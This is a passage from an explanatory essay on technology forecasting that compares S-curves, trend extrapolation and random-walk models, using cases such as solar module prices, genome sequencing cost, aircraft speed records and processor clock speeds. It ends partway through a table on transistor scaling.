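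Modis counters the bias towards low ceilings by running several fits with different data weights and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis replied to critics that this was within the expected error and that he had "simply been unlucky".

One miss of that size doesn't discredit the method. Modis regards logistic growth as a natural law that holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of event that occurred during the period the data cover. Anyone can therefore explain away a single failure as bad luck or an unnatural event, so tests on many technologies are more informative.

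### Tests on real technologies

In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) compared logistic curves with ARIMA, a simple statistical baseline that predicts each value from recent values and recent errors. They used the monthly number of research papers in each of 148 fields as a stand-in for technological progress. For each field, they fitted both models to the first third of the record and forecast the next three years, then did the same with the first two-thirds.

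The median errors were similar, 36% for the S-curve and 38% for the baseline. The mean errors were 985% for the S-curve and 50% for the baseline, because the S-curve forecasts were occasionally far too high. When a field had not yet taken off, the fitting program still had to place the steep part of the curve somewhere, and placing it just after the data ended worsened the fit least. The forecast then showed very rapid growth that never happened.

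Glavackij and colleagues recommend the baseline over the S-curve, which is sensible for young fields. But in a smaller set of fields, which they also used to test a neural network, the S-curve did better than the baseline once it had two-thirds of the record, with a mean error of 35% against 50%. The S-curve's errors on young fields were also in the opposite direction from Wagenvoort's. An S-curve fitted before take-off can predict a boom that doesn't happen, while one fitted once growth is under way tends to put the ceiling too low.

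Counts of papers measure researchers' interest more directly than a technology's performance. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year for 25 technologies, including light bulbs, computer memory, monitors, printers and car batteries. They fitted each model to all but the last five years of data, then forecast those five years. The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale and its rough equivalent as a percentage.

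| Model | Median error | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 57% |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 | 36% |
| Bass S-curve, based on how buyers adopt products | 0.28 | 32% |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 31% |
| No further improvement | 0.24 | 27% |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 22% |

All three S-curves predicted better than exponential growth, but slightly worse than assuming that the technology would never improve again. Sood and colleagues' own model, Step And Wait, did best. It assumes that performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. The S-curves' advantage over exponential growth was also fragile. When Sood and colleagues gave the models extra information, such as the number of competing technologies, the exponential model's error fell to 0.30 and the logistic's rose to 0.31.

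A five-year test favours the assumption of no change, because many products don't improve in that time. Over thirty years, the assumption would fail badly for most of these technologies. But the pauses are also a serious problem for S-curves, because a curve fitted during one would show the technology at its ceiling. Sood and colleagues estimate that incandescent bulbs went about 20 years between improvements on average, and optical storage about 11, with a typical jump of more than threefold when the improvement came.

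Fitted S-curves can also mislead about adoption, as wind and solar power show. Jakhmola found in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* that growth typically stops accelerating when the technology supplies about 3% of electricity, then continues at a fairly steady pace with spurts and lulls. On a logistic curve, an inflection point at 3% implies a ceiling of 6%, but Denmark now gets more than half its electricity from wind. In hindcasts, measures based on these growth phases outperformed fitted S-curves.

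The strongest recent evidence for S-curves comes from Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. They collected the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested forecasts made at different points in each. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when made decades ahead, with the technology at only 5% of its eventual level.

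This is consistent with the simulations because the forecasts use more than the early data. Wagenvoort and colleagues use a flexible S-curve and a Bayesian method that combines the technology's own record with what they learned from other technologies. Those technologies' histories provide some of the information about the ceiling that the early data lack.

The choice of technologies makes the result look better than it should, though. The version in Wagenvoort's thesis included only technologies whose records covered a complete S-curve, but a forecaster doesn't know whether a current technology will complete one. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries, found that adoption does not follow a logistic curve when researchers measure how intensively people use a technology.

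The method also produces wide ranges when the ceiling is far off. For solar power in 2050, Wagenvoort and colleagues give a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold spread. This range shows the uncertainty better than a single curve would, but does little to reduce uncertainty about the ceiling.

### When to trust an S-curve

An S-curve is on firmer ground when the forecaster knows the ceiling from some other source. The logistic equation then becomes

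ln(y/(L − y)) = k(t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point. The right-hand side is a straight line in time, so the forecaster needs to estimate only its slope and position. Market shares, with their known ceiling, suit this method, although Marchetti and Nakicenovic's forecast for coal shows that a technology need not keep to the line.

The independent estimate of the ceiling also has to be right. Sandberg and colleagues use peak oil as an example. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, drew American oil production as a curve that rose, peaked and fell, so that cumulative production followed an S-curve. He took the ceiling from estimates of how much oil the country would ever produce, not from fitting the curve. A total of 150 billion barrels put the peak around 1965, and 200 billion put it around 1970.

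Production did peak in 1970, and it declined for most of the next four decades. Then drillers combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock to release the oil inside. Production passed its 1970 record in 2018, and the country has now pumped more oil than Hubbert's higher estimate. He had based his ceiling on what drillers could recover with the methods he could foresee, and new methods increased that amount. He made the same kind of mistake as the chip engineers, though his forecast was useful for much longer than theirs.

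Without an independent ceiling, the forecaster needs data that already show the slowdown, and can check for it by plotting the proportional growth rate against the level reached. On a logistic curve, the points fall along a straight line that reaches zero at L. For the technology with a ceiling of 100, growth falls only from 0.35 to 0.32 in the first six years, which noise could easily hide, but by year 13 it has halved to about 0.18. If the points show no clear decline, any ceiling the fitting program reports comes from the choice of curve.

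A decline can still be a pause like those Sood and colleagues found. The forecaster should treat it as evidence of a ceiling only if it has lasted longer than earlier lulls in the same technology.

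## Extending the trend without a ceiling

If a technology's improvement shows no sign of slowing, a forecaster can assume it will continue at its past rate, without a ceiling. This is called trend extrapolation, and its best-known example is Gordon Moore's forecast for computer chips.

### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Moore, director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest to make. A chip with fewer components wasted packaging, and one with more was too likely to contain a defect. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964.

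In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) noted that the number of components per circuit that minimized the cost per component had doubled roughly every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. The number was about 50 in 1965, so he expected about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

Moore also checked that this was physically possible. Engineers could already fit 500 components along an inch of silicon, or 250,000 in a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. Every source of heat in a flat chip is close to a surface that can be cooled. He knew of no law of nature that limited the share of chips that would work, in the way that thermodynamics often limits the yield of a chemical reaction. Moore was asking whether the next ten years of progress were physically possible, which is much easier to answer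 than Newcomb's question of how far a technology can ever go.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that the number of components per chip had indeed roughly doubled every year. He was now plotting the most complex chips instead of those with the lowest cost per component, so the two forecasts are for slightly different quantities.

Moore then divided the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, such as wasting less space between components. Designers had nearly run out of wasted space, and Moore thought they could gain at most another factor of four. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer. Those two changes alone would have doubled the number of components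 per chip about every 21 months, and he forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Forecasters can use this technique to predict a change of pace without knowing the technology's overall ceiling, as long as one cause of past progress is close to its own limit.

By 2015, according to the technology news site MacSurfer, Intel's high-end Xeon processor had 4.3 billion transistors. Moore's rate of doubling every two years, starting from 65,000 in 1975, would have given 68 billion. The Xeon count implies doubling every two and a half years, or growth of 32% a year instead of Moore's 41%. The comparison is rough because Moore's 1975 chip was a memory chip, which packs components more tightly than a processor. Moore had the growth rate nearly right over forty years, far longer than he had claimed to see ahead, but the small error in the rate compounded into a 16-fold error in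 the count.

### A trend with a margin of error

Moore gave no margin of error for either forecast. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how to calculate one in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using a random walk with drift. In this model, cost changes each year by a steady percentage plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average annual change in y) and n is the shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures how erratic the technology's cost is. A technology with μ = −0.10 gets about 10% cheaper in a typical year. If K is 0.15, the annual change in y is between −0.25 and +0.05 in about two years out of three.

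In this model, shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage raises the price by 20%, the forecaster extends the trend from the higher price. Someone who fits a straight line through all the data would expect the price to drop back to the line.

The central forecast for τ years ahead is

ŷ(t + τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ

where μ̂ is the average of the last m annual changes. When the forecaster adds up those changes, all the prices in between cancel out, so μ̂ depends only on the first price and the last. In money, the forecast is the latest price multiplied by e^(μ̂τ). This is a median, so the model gives the true price an equal chance of being higher or lower.

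The variance of the error in y is

K² × (τ + τ²/m) × (m − 1)/(m − 3)

K² is the variance of a single year's shock. The τ in the bracket comes from the τ future shocks, whose variances add because the shocks are independent.

The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift, μ. The forecaster estimates μ from m noisy changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. Any error in it recurs in every year of the forecast, so over τ years the error is multiplied by τ and its variance by τ². This is how Moore's small error in the growth rate led to a large error in his forecast.

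The last factor, (m − 1)/(m − 3), is needed because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same short record. It doubles the variance when m is 5 but adds only 7% when m is 33.

Suppose K is 0.15, the record contains 15 annual changes and the forecast is for ten years ahead. The bracket is 10 + 100/15 = 16.7. Multiplying by K², which is 0.0225, gives 0.375, and multiplying by 14/12 gives 0.44. The square root, 0.66, is one standard deviation in natural logarithms. Since e^0.66 is about 1.9, the price has roughly a two in three chance of ending within a factor of 1.9 of the forecast.

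The next table repeats the calculation for other horizons.

| Years ahead (τ) | Future shocks (τ) | Error in the drift (τ²/m) | Standard deviation | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 26.7 | 1.11 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 1.54 | 4.7 |

Nearly all the uncertainty in short forecasts comes from future shocks, but once a forecast extends further ahead than the record extends back, most of it comes from error in the estimated drift. The formula has no term for a ceiling, so its ranges are reliable only if nothing systematically slows the technology down.

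### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including chemicals, memory chips, beer and solar modules. They estimated the drift from five annual changes at a time and made all 8,212 forecasts they could check. If the model is right, the errors from every technology should follow the same known distribution once they are scaled by the size the formula predicts.

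The errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the rate the formula predicted. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so a forecaster who used the formula would have been overconfident.

Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between shocks. A year in which cost falls unusually fast tends to precede another, so bad luck cancels out less often than the simple model assumes. They replaced each independent shock with

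n(t) = v(t) + θv(t − 1)

where v is a fresh shock and θ is the share of last year's that carries over. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. In the worked example above, this correction widens the range from a factor of 1.9 either way to a factor of 2.4.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" sets θ, the autocorrelation parameter in its cost model, to 0.63 because that value makes the predicted errors match the actual ones, so the match is partly built in. Estimates of θ from the cost records themselves averaged only about 0.25, which left the forecast ranges too narrow. The higher value may therefore be compensating for other faults in the model. It is still worth using because it gives ranges of about the right width.

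Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond used more of the past, up to 16 annual changes, the most they could test widely. If technologies had often been running into limits, recent data should have given better forecasts than long records, which include faster growth from earlier years. However, forecasts for more than 11 years ahead were slightly too optimistic on average. A gradual slowdown would have that effect, although few of the records were long enough to test it.

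Trend extrapolation did much better in these results than in those of Sood and colleagues, who found that assuming exponential growth gave worse predictions than assuming no improvement. They measured the performance of the best product on sale, which often stays flat for years and then jumps, whereas costs tend to change a little every year. They also fitted a curve to the whole record. A random walk starts from the latest figure, so it is less likely to be far off over the next few years.

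*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had already compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, many of them the same.

| Rule | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Total production to date | Best overall |
| Wright, with a delay | Total production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Almost as good, but weaker over long periods |
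| Goddard | Annual production | Weakest over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and annual production | Weak over long periods |
| Nordhaus | Time and total production | Dropped because its forecasts were so poor |

The differences between the five remaining rules were small. The choice of rule mattered about a tenth as much as how predictable the technology was. Wright's rule had an advantage in this test because it used actual production figures for the forecast years.

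Nordhaus's rule matched past data well, but its forecasts had large, erratic errors, a sign that it was fitting noise. Nagy and colleagues think the extra parameter in the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen rule caused a milder version of the same problem. The ceiling in an S-curve is also an extra parameter, so leaving it out can improve a forecast even when everyone agrees that a ceiling exists.

### The solar forecast

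Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices, which is a harder test than a hindcast. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, down from about $1,910 in 1956 after adjusting for inflation. Using 33 annual changes, they estimated the drift at −0.10 and K at 0.15, which gives a median price of $0.15 per watt in 2030. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

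In the formula, seventeen years of drift lower the logarithm of the price by 1.7, and the standard deviation, after correcting for correlated shocks, is 1.03. To return to its 2013 level, the price would have to end 1.65 standard deviations above the forecast, and the probability of that is about 5%.

Solar module prices are now very unlikely to return to their 2013 level by 2030. Chinese manufacturers were exporting standard modules for $0.109 per watt in July 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026), and that price would have to rise about tenfold after inflation. But a forecaster deserves little credit when an event with a 5% probability doesn't happen. Checking where actual prices fell within the predicted range is more informative.

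For 2025 the model gives a median of $0.25, or about $0.34 in 2025 money, and a 95% range from about $0.07 to $1.70. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), the annual cost report of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives average European prices of $0.15 for high-efficiency modules and $0.27 for two-sided ones, the most widely used type. The Chinese export price was $0.088 in November 2025, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease* (2025).

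All three prices are inside the range and below the median. The comparison is approximate because no single series covers the whole period. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), for example, uses Farmer and Lafond's figures up to 2009 and European market prices after that. Some of the 2025 prices were also too low to last. Dardour and colleagues report that Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and often sold modules at around or below production cost. But even twice the November export price would have been well below the median forecast, so the model underestimated how far solar prices would fall.

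The International Energy Agency was far more cautious. Its *Technology Roadmap Solar Photovoltaic Energy* (2014) stated that the "era of rapid price decreases" for solar cells and modules was "probably over". The table compares three of the roadmap's figures with the 2025 figures given by Dardour and colleagues.

| Measure | Roadmap figure | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Module price per watt | $0.30–0.40 by 2035 | $0.15–0.27 in Europe |
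| Average cost of a large solar plant, per kilowatt | $700 by 2050 | $667 |
| World solar capacity | 1,700 gigawatts by 2030 | 2,393 gigawatts |

For 2035, the random walk gives a median module price of $0.09, about a quarter of the roadmap's figure. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Solar Fast* objects that the roadmap described a goal and the policies needed to reach it, not a prediction. That is fair for the capacity figure, but it makes the error look worse, because the 1,700 gigawatts came from a scenario with strong climate policies, including a carbon price that most of the world never adopted, and the world still passed it in 2024, six years early. The objection doesn't apply to the roadmap's remark about the end of rapid price falls, which was an incorrect prediction.

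Other official forecasts varied in accuracy. In 2016 IRENA expected solar prices to fall 59% by 2025, according to pv magazine's *IRENA forecasts 59% solar PV price reduction by 2025*. This was close, as the average cost of building a large solar plant fell by about 70% in the decade to 2025. Most of the models economists use to plan energy policy did badly. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) found that these models had projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, but costs fell by about 15% a year. Many of the models included a minimum cost, and real costs repeatedly fell below it. The modellers had no physical basis for that minimum, and their forecasts would have been better without one.

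Trend extrapolation did not predict the use of solar energy well, though. Farmer and Lafond also extended the growth in use, which had averaged 42.5% a year for three decades, and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. At that rate, the 135 gigawatts installed by 2013 would have grown to over 9,000 by the end of 2025, nearly four times the actual figure. Farmer and Lafond gave no margin of error for this projection, but they had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

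One shock to solar prices did reverse. According to the IEA, a shortage of manufacturing capacity had kept modules at $4 per watt in 2008. A random walk starting from that price, with costs falling 10% a year, would have predicted about $2.70 in 2012, but the price was $0.80. Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to data up to 2009 and forecast that solar costs would drop sharply back to the line, which they did. When a forecaster knows that a temporary shortage has raised the price, the trend line is a better starting point than the latest price.

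### Technologies missing from the data

The most serious objection to these hindcasts is that the technologies in them had already succeeded. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because somebody had published their costs. They then used each technology's full record to drop 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude nuclear power, so the test left out some of the cases where an optimist would have been most wrong.

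Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken cost and production figures. This excluded products that failed after five years and products that nobody had yet managed to sell, such as electricity from fusion. Research cited in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found that technologies can improve a great deal before anyone sells them, but the data include hardly any of that early progress.

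To check whether their results depended on the choice of technologies, Farmer and Lafond removed about half of them at random and repeated this 10,000 times. The pattern of errors barely changed. This rules out a few unusual technologies as the cause of the result, but it doesn't answer the objection about survivorship bias, because every sample was still drawn only from technologies that had survived.

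A better defence is that the random-walk model estimates drift from each technology's own record rather than assuming improvement, so it would have predicted rising costs for nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond note that experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were about three times too low for several decades, and extending the trend would probably have been more accurate. The most important missing failures are therefore technologies that improved quickly for a few years and then stalled. The model would have extended their early progress, and including them would have widened the ranges.

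The surviving technologies are also a narrow group. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of the 53 as chemicals, most of which got cheaper by 2–10% a year. Only five of the 53 got cheaper by more than about 12% a year (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing), so the evidence that trends persist in very fast-moving fields comes from those five.

Fast-moving technologies are also harder to forecast, because K tends to rise with the rate of improvement. For DNA sequencing, the drift was −0.84 and K was 0.83, estimated from 12 annual changes. The central forecast is that cost will fall 67-fold in five years. Even before the correction for correlated shocks, the range within one standard deviation of that forecast runs from a 6-fold fall to a fall of about 770-fold.

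None of these ranges includes the chance that a new technology will fail before anyone can record its cost. A forecaster has to estimate that chance separately, and the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped are a poor guide, because even those lasted long enough for someone to track their costs.

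## Trends that changed slope: sequencing cost, aircraft speed and clock speed

A technology's rate of improvement can change even when no theoretical ceiling is near, and trend extrapolation then fails. The cost of DNA sequencing began to fall much faster in 2008, then slowed its decline sharply around 2012. Aircraft speed records rose faster in the 1950s and stopped rising in 1976. Processor clock speeds rose about 40% a year until 2004 and have risen very little since.

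### The envelope curve

In the 1960s Robert Ayres, a physicist at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, promoted a way to forecast technologies that advance through a series of designs. Each design improves quickly and levels off near its limit, and then a newer one overtakes it. Ayres drew a line, called the envelope curve, along the tops of the individual designs' performance curves and extended it into the future. The forecaster doesn't need to know what the next design will be, but must assume it will arrive in time to continue the trend.

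The slope of the envelope depends on how much better each design is than the last and how often a new one arrives. If each is ten times better and they arrive seven years apart, the envelope rises 39% a year, even though each design eventually stops improving. If they arrive fourteen years apart, it rises only 18% a year. If they arrive seven years apart but each is only three times better, it rises 17% a year. The growth rate can therefore halve even when no ceiling is near.

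Particle accelerators followed an envelope curve. In the first cyclotrons, an electric field pushed the particles each time they came round. At very high speeds, relativity makes particles harder to accelerate, so they fell out of step with the field. Physicists solved this by changing the timing of the field, and later by strengthening the magnets as the particles gained energy. From the 1930s to the 1980s, such changes raised the record energy roughly tenfold every six or seven years.

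Then, in 1993, the US Congress cancelled the next machine, the Superconducting Super Collider, because of its cost. The record for collision energy passed from the Tevatron near Chicago, which was running at 1.8 trillion electronvolts by 1987, to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which reached 13 trillion in 2015. To track the long-run trend, physicists convert each collision to the energy a single beam would need to match it by hitting a stationary target. On that scale, energy rose about 50-fold in 28 years, while the earlier rate would have given at least a 10,000-fold gain.

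The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* warns that extrapolation becomes less reliable when the forces behind a trend change. For an envelope curve, those forces include someone's willingness to pay for the next design.

### The cost of sequencing a genome

Until 2007, the sequencing centres funded by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) used the Sanger method, in which a machine reads DNA fragments of 500–600 letters in thin glass tubes. The machines that replaced it read millions of fragments at once. Most are only 75–150 letters long, so a computer works out where each fragment belongs by comparing it with an already sequenced genome.

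Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the institute's cost series from 2001 to 2022. It falls into five periods.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Rate of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% a year |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% a year |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 16% a year |
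| April to October 2015 | $4,211 | $1,245 | 70% in six months |
| October 2015 to 2022 | $1,245 | about $500–600 | about 12% a year |

Under the usual version of Moore's law, costs halve every two years, or fall 29% a year. The cost of sequencing fell slightly faster than that until 2007, far faster for the next four years, and more slowly for most of the time since.

The 2008 break in the data makes the change in sequencing technology look more sudden than it was. According to NHGRI, its figures up to October 2007 come from Sanger machines and those from January 2008 come from the new ones. Companies had been selling the new machines since 2005, but the break appears only when NHGRI's centres switched their routine production to them.

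The cost per genome also understates how much the machines improved. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumed that most of the new machines would have to read each part of the genome 30 times, compared with six times for the Sanger method. The cost per letter fell more than 4,000-fold between October 2007 and October 2011, while the cost per genome fell about 920-fold.

A physical limit can't explain the slowdown around 2012, because the cost has fallen by more than 90% since then. Weaker competition is a more likely cause. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that machines from one company, Illumina, quickly dominated production, and that NHGRI stopped collecting figures on the two rival systems in early 2013. In 2015 Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines that work in parallel, cut the cost by two thirds in three months with largely the same chemistry. Illumina may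 have had little reason to offer such a saving sooner, though the timing alone doesn't prove that.

NHGRI's series ends in 2022. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single series will replace it, because laboratories now use many kinds of machine for different purposes. More recent figures come mainly from manufacturers. Ultima Genomics, a Californian company, advertised a $100 genome in 2022 and an $80 one in 2025. In October 2026 it announced a machine upgrade that brings the price to $60 (Ultima Genomics, 2026). Human Progress' *San Diego Startup Goes Toe to Toe With Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina* (2026) reports that a competitor, Element Biosciences, offered a $100 genome in February 2026, half the price of one sequenced on Illumina's NovaSeq.

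These prices usually cover only chemicals and other supplies, while NHGRI also counted labour, equipment and overheads. Comparing the $500–600 and $60 figures directly would therefore be misleading. Ultima's own prices have fallen by about 11% a year since 2022, close to the rate in NHGRI's last period.

### Forecasts of sequencing cost

The first cost forecasts were for the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence one human genome. In 1985, workshop participants expected it to cost about $100 million. In 1988, a National Academy of Sciences panel proposed spending $200 million a year for fifteen years, or $3 billion. The project took thirteen years and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The panel's estimate was accurate, but it also became the budget, which made it easier to meet than a forecast of a market price.

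In 2003 the physicist Rob Carlson published charts of rising productivity in biology laboratories, which journalists named "Carlson curves". He explained in synthesis.cc's *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology* (2005) that he had not meant them as a quantitative prediction, though he guessed that they gave a lower bound on future progress. He argued that the pace of chip-making depends on factories that cost billions of dollars, while biology is much cheaper and so should change faster.

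Carlson's guess was right on average for sequencing cost. NHGRI's cost halved every 16 months between 2001 and the start of 2005, and about every 14 months from then until 2022. But nearly all of the extra progress came before 2012, and his lower bound was far too optimistic from 2012 on.

The target of a $1,000 genome started as a joke. One of the planners of NHGRI's programme told the American magazine Worth that somebody suggested the figure when the group was discussing a goal for the next ten years. The planner recalled that it was "completely ludicrous", but it went into the institute's strategy, along with an interim goal of a hundredfold reduction. NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program* dates the first calls for research proposals to early 2004. The cost of sequencing a genome fell below $100,000 in the second half of 2009 and reached $1,245 in October 2015, so the target was only slightly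 too ambitious.

Trend extrapolation would have done much worse. Continuing the 2001–2007 trend gives a cost of about $237,000 in October 2015, 190 times the actual cost. The random-walk formula from the previous section would not have allowed for such a large error, because costs had fallen fairly steadily. In its basic version, one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7 either way, and the actual cost was about five standard deviations below the forecast.

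A forecaster who started again in October 2011, extrapolating only from the four years of rapid progress, would have made the opposite mistake. The predicted cost for October 2015 would have been $8, about 150 times too low. This second forecast would have been almost as bad as the first, even though using only recent data seems sensible after a trend has changed.

Many people expected the rapid progress to last. In 2010 Physics Today reported that the growth of sequencing had far outpaced Moore's law and "shows no signs of abating". The rapid growth continued for about another year before slowing.

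The Archon Genomics X Prize, a private competition, offered $10 million for sequencing 100 genomes in 30 days at $1,000 each, with at most one error per million letters. Its founders cancelled it in August 2013, during the slowdown, because they felt it had been "Outpaced by Innovation", according to *Evolution of the cost of sequencing a human genome*. NHGRI's cost that summer was still about $5,500, for sequencing that didn't have to meet the prize's accuracy standard. The founders were right that companies would get close to $1,000 without a prize, but nobody had yet met the prize's requirements.

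### How many people would have their genomes sequenced

Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data*, forecast that between 100 million and 2 billion people could have had their genomes sequenced by 2025. They counted about 250,000 human genomes finished or in progress in 2015. To reach the forecast, that total had to double every 14 months at the low end or every 9 months at the high end. The world's output of sequence data had been doubling every seven months, so both ends of the forecast looked cautious.

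Stephens and colleagues also argued from demand. England, Saudi Arabia, the United States and China had announced large sequencing projects, and they thought perhaps 25% of people in developed countries and half that share elsewhere might eventually take part. Those shares come to about 1.2 billion people, well short of the top of their range. Sequencing that many people also required costs to fall by a factor of ten to a hundred or more, and they made their forecast three years into the slowdown.

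Nobody keeps a complete count of the people who have had a genome or exome sequenced, but the total is almost certainly far below 100 million. The exome is the 1–2% of the genome that codes for proteins. *The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) gives the number only as "many millions". The largest collection in *The Evolving Global Landscape of Genomic Initiatives* (House, Gaentzsch and Rickwood) has 2 million exomes.

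Even much looser counts fall short. The health data company IQVIA reported that genomic projects had analysed 38 million genomes by early 2020. That figure includes genotyping, a cheaper test that checks only selected positions in the DNA. IQVIA expected 52 million by 2025. House and colleagues found that projects with figures for both 2020 and 2025 had added 14.6 million people between those years.

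A forecast that covered only medical use also looks much too high. In 2019 Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute said that he and his colleagues expected health services to sequence over 60 million patients by 2025 (Nicolaus, *National Genomic Data Initiatives*, 2019). As with solar power, the amount of use was harder to forecast than the cost. Cheap sequencing makes a national programme affordable, but doctors still need a reason to order the test and somebody to interpret the result.

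### Aircraft speed

The official speed record for aircraft that take off under their own power rose for more than sixty years. These are some of the main steps.

| Year | Aircraft | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin racer | 127 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C racer | 267 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 seaplane | 441 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor, a jet | 606 |
| 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | 822 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | 1,132 |
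| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 2,070 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 2,193 |

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined the aircraft speed record from 1903 to 1976. The record had been rising by 16 mph a year before the British Fairey Delta 2 added 310 mph in a few months, about 19 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts put the growth after that flight at 129 mph a year.

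That pace didn't last either. The record rose by only 123 mph between 1965 and 1976, and the SR-71 still holds it. If it had kept rising by 129 mph a year after 1965, it would now be about 10,000 mph.

The laws of physics allow much higher speeds. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 4,520 mph in 1967. Engineers could also have built a faster jet, but no government wanted one enough to pay for it. Air resistance heats a fast aircraft's surface enough to weaken aluminium, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium, at great expense. Air forces also had less use for speed once missiles could shoot down high-flying bombers and satellites could photograph enemy territory.

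Airliner speeds rose from about 200 mph in the 1930s to nearly 600 mph with the first large jets. In the 1960s planners assumed that supersonic travel would come next. The British and French builders of Concorde expected a market for about 350 aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration forecast sales of 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing gave its 747 a raised cockpit partly so that airlines could convert it to carry freight when supersonic aircraft took over passenger travel.

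The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, of which 14 entered airline service, and the Soviet Union built 16 Tu-144s. Congress ended funding for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Boeing went on to build more than 1,500 747s. A Concorde used about as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a 747 with four times as many passengers, and oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise.

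These forecasts failed because forecasters assumed that airlines wanted to maximise speed. Airlines cared more about cost per passenger, which kept falling after speeds stopped rising.

Writers on accelerating progress often tell a story that makes extrapolating speed curves look more successful. In 1953, the story goes, the US Air Force plotted vehicle speeds, extended the curve and concluded that something would reach orbital speed by 1957, the year the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The story circulates without the original chart, so it should not count as a successful forecast. Even if the chart exists, Sputnik went up on a rocket, and a curve that combines aircraft with rockets can't show when aircraft will stop getting faster.

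### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's first Pentium ran at 66 megahertz (million steps per second) in 1993, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 megahertz, or 3.8 gigahertz, in late 2004. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 gigahertz for short periods. If clock speeds had kept growing at the earlier rate, that chip would have run at more than 3,000 gigahertz.

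The obstacle was heat. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that engineers could shrink a transistor, lower its voltage by the same proportion and run it faster without making the chip hotter. The next table shows what happens when each dimension shrinks to 0.7 times its previous size.

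| Quantity, relative to the old chip | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
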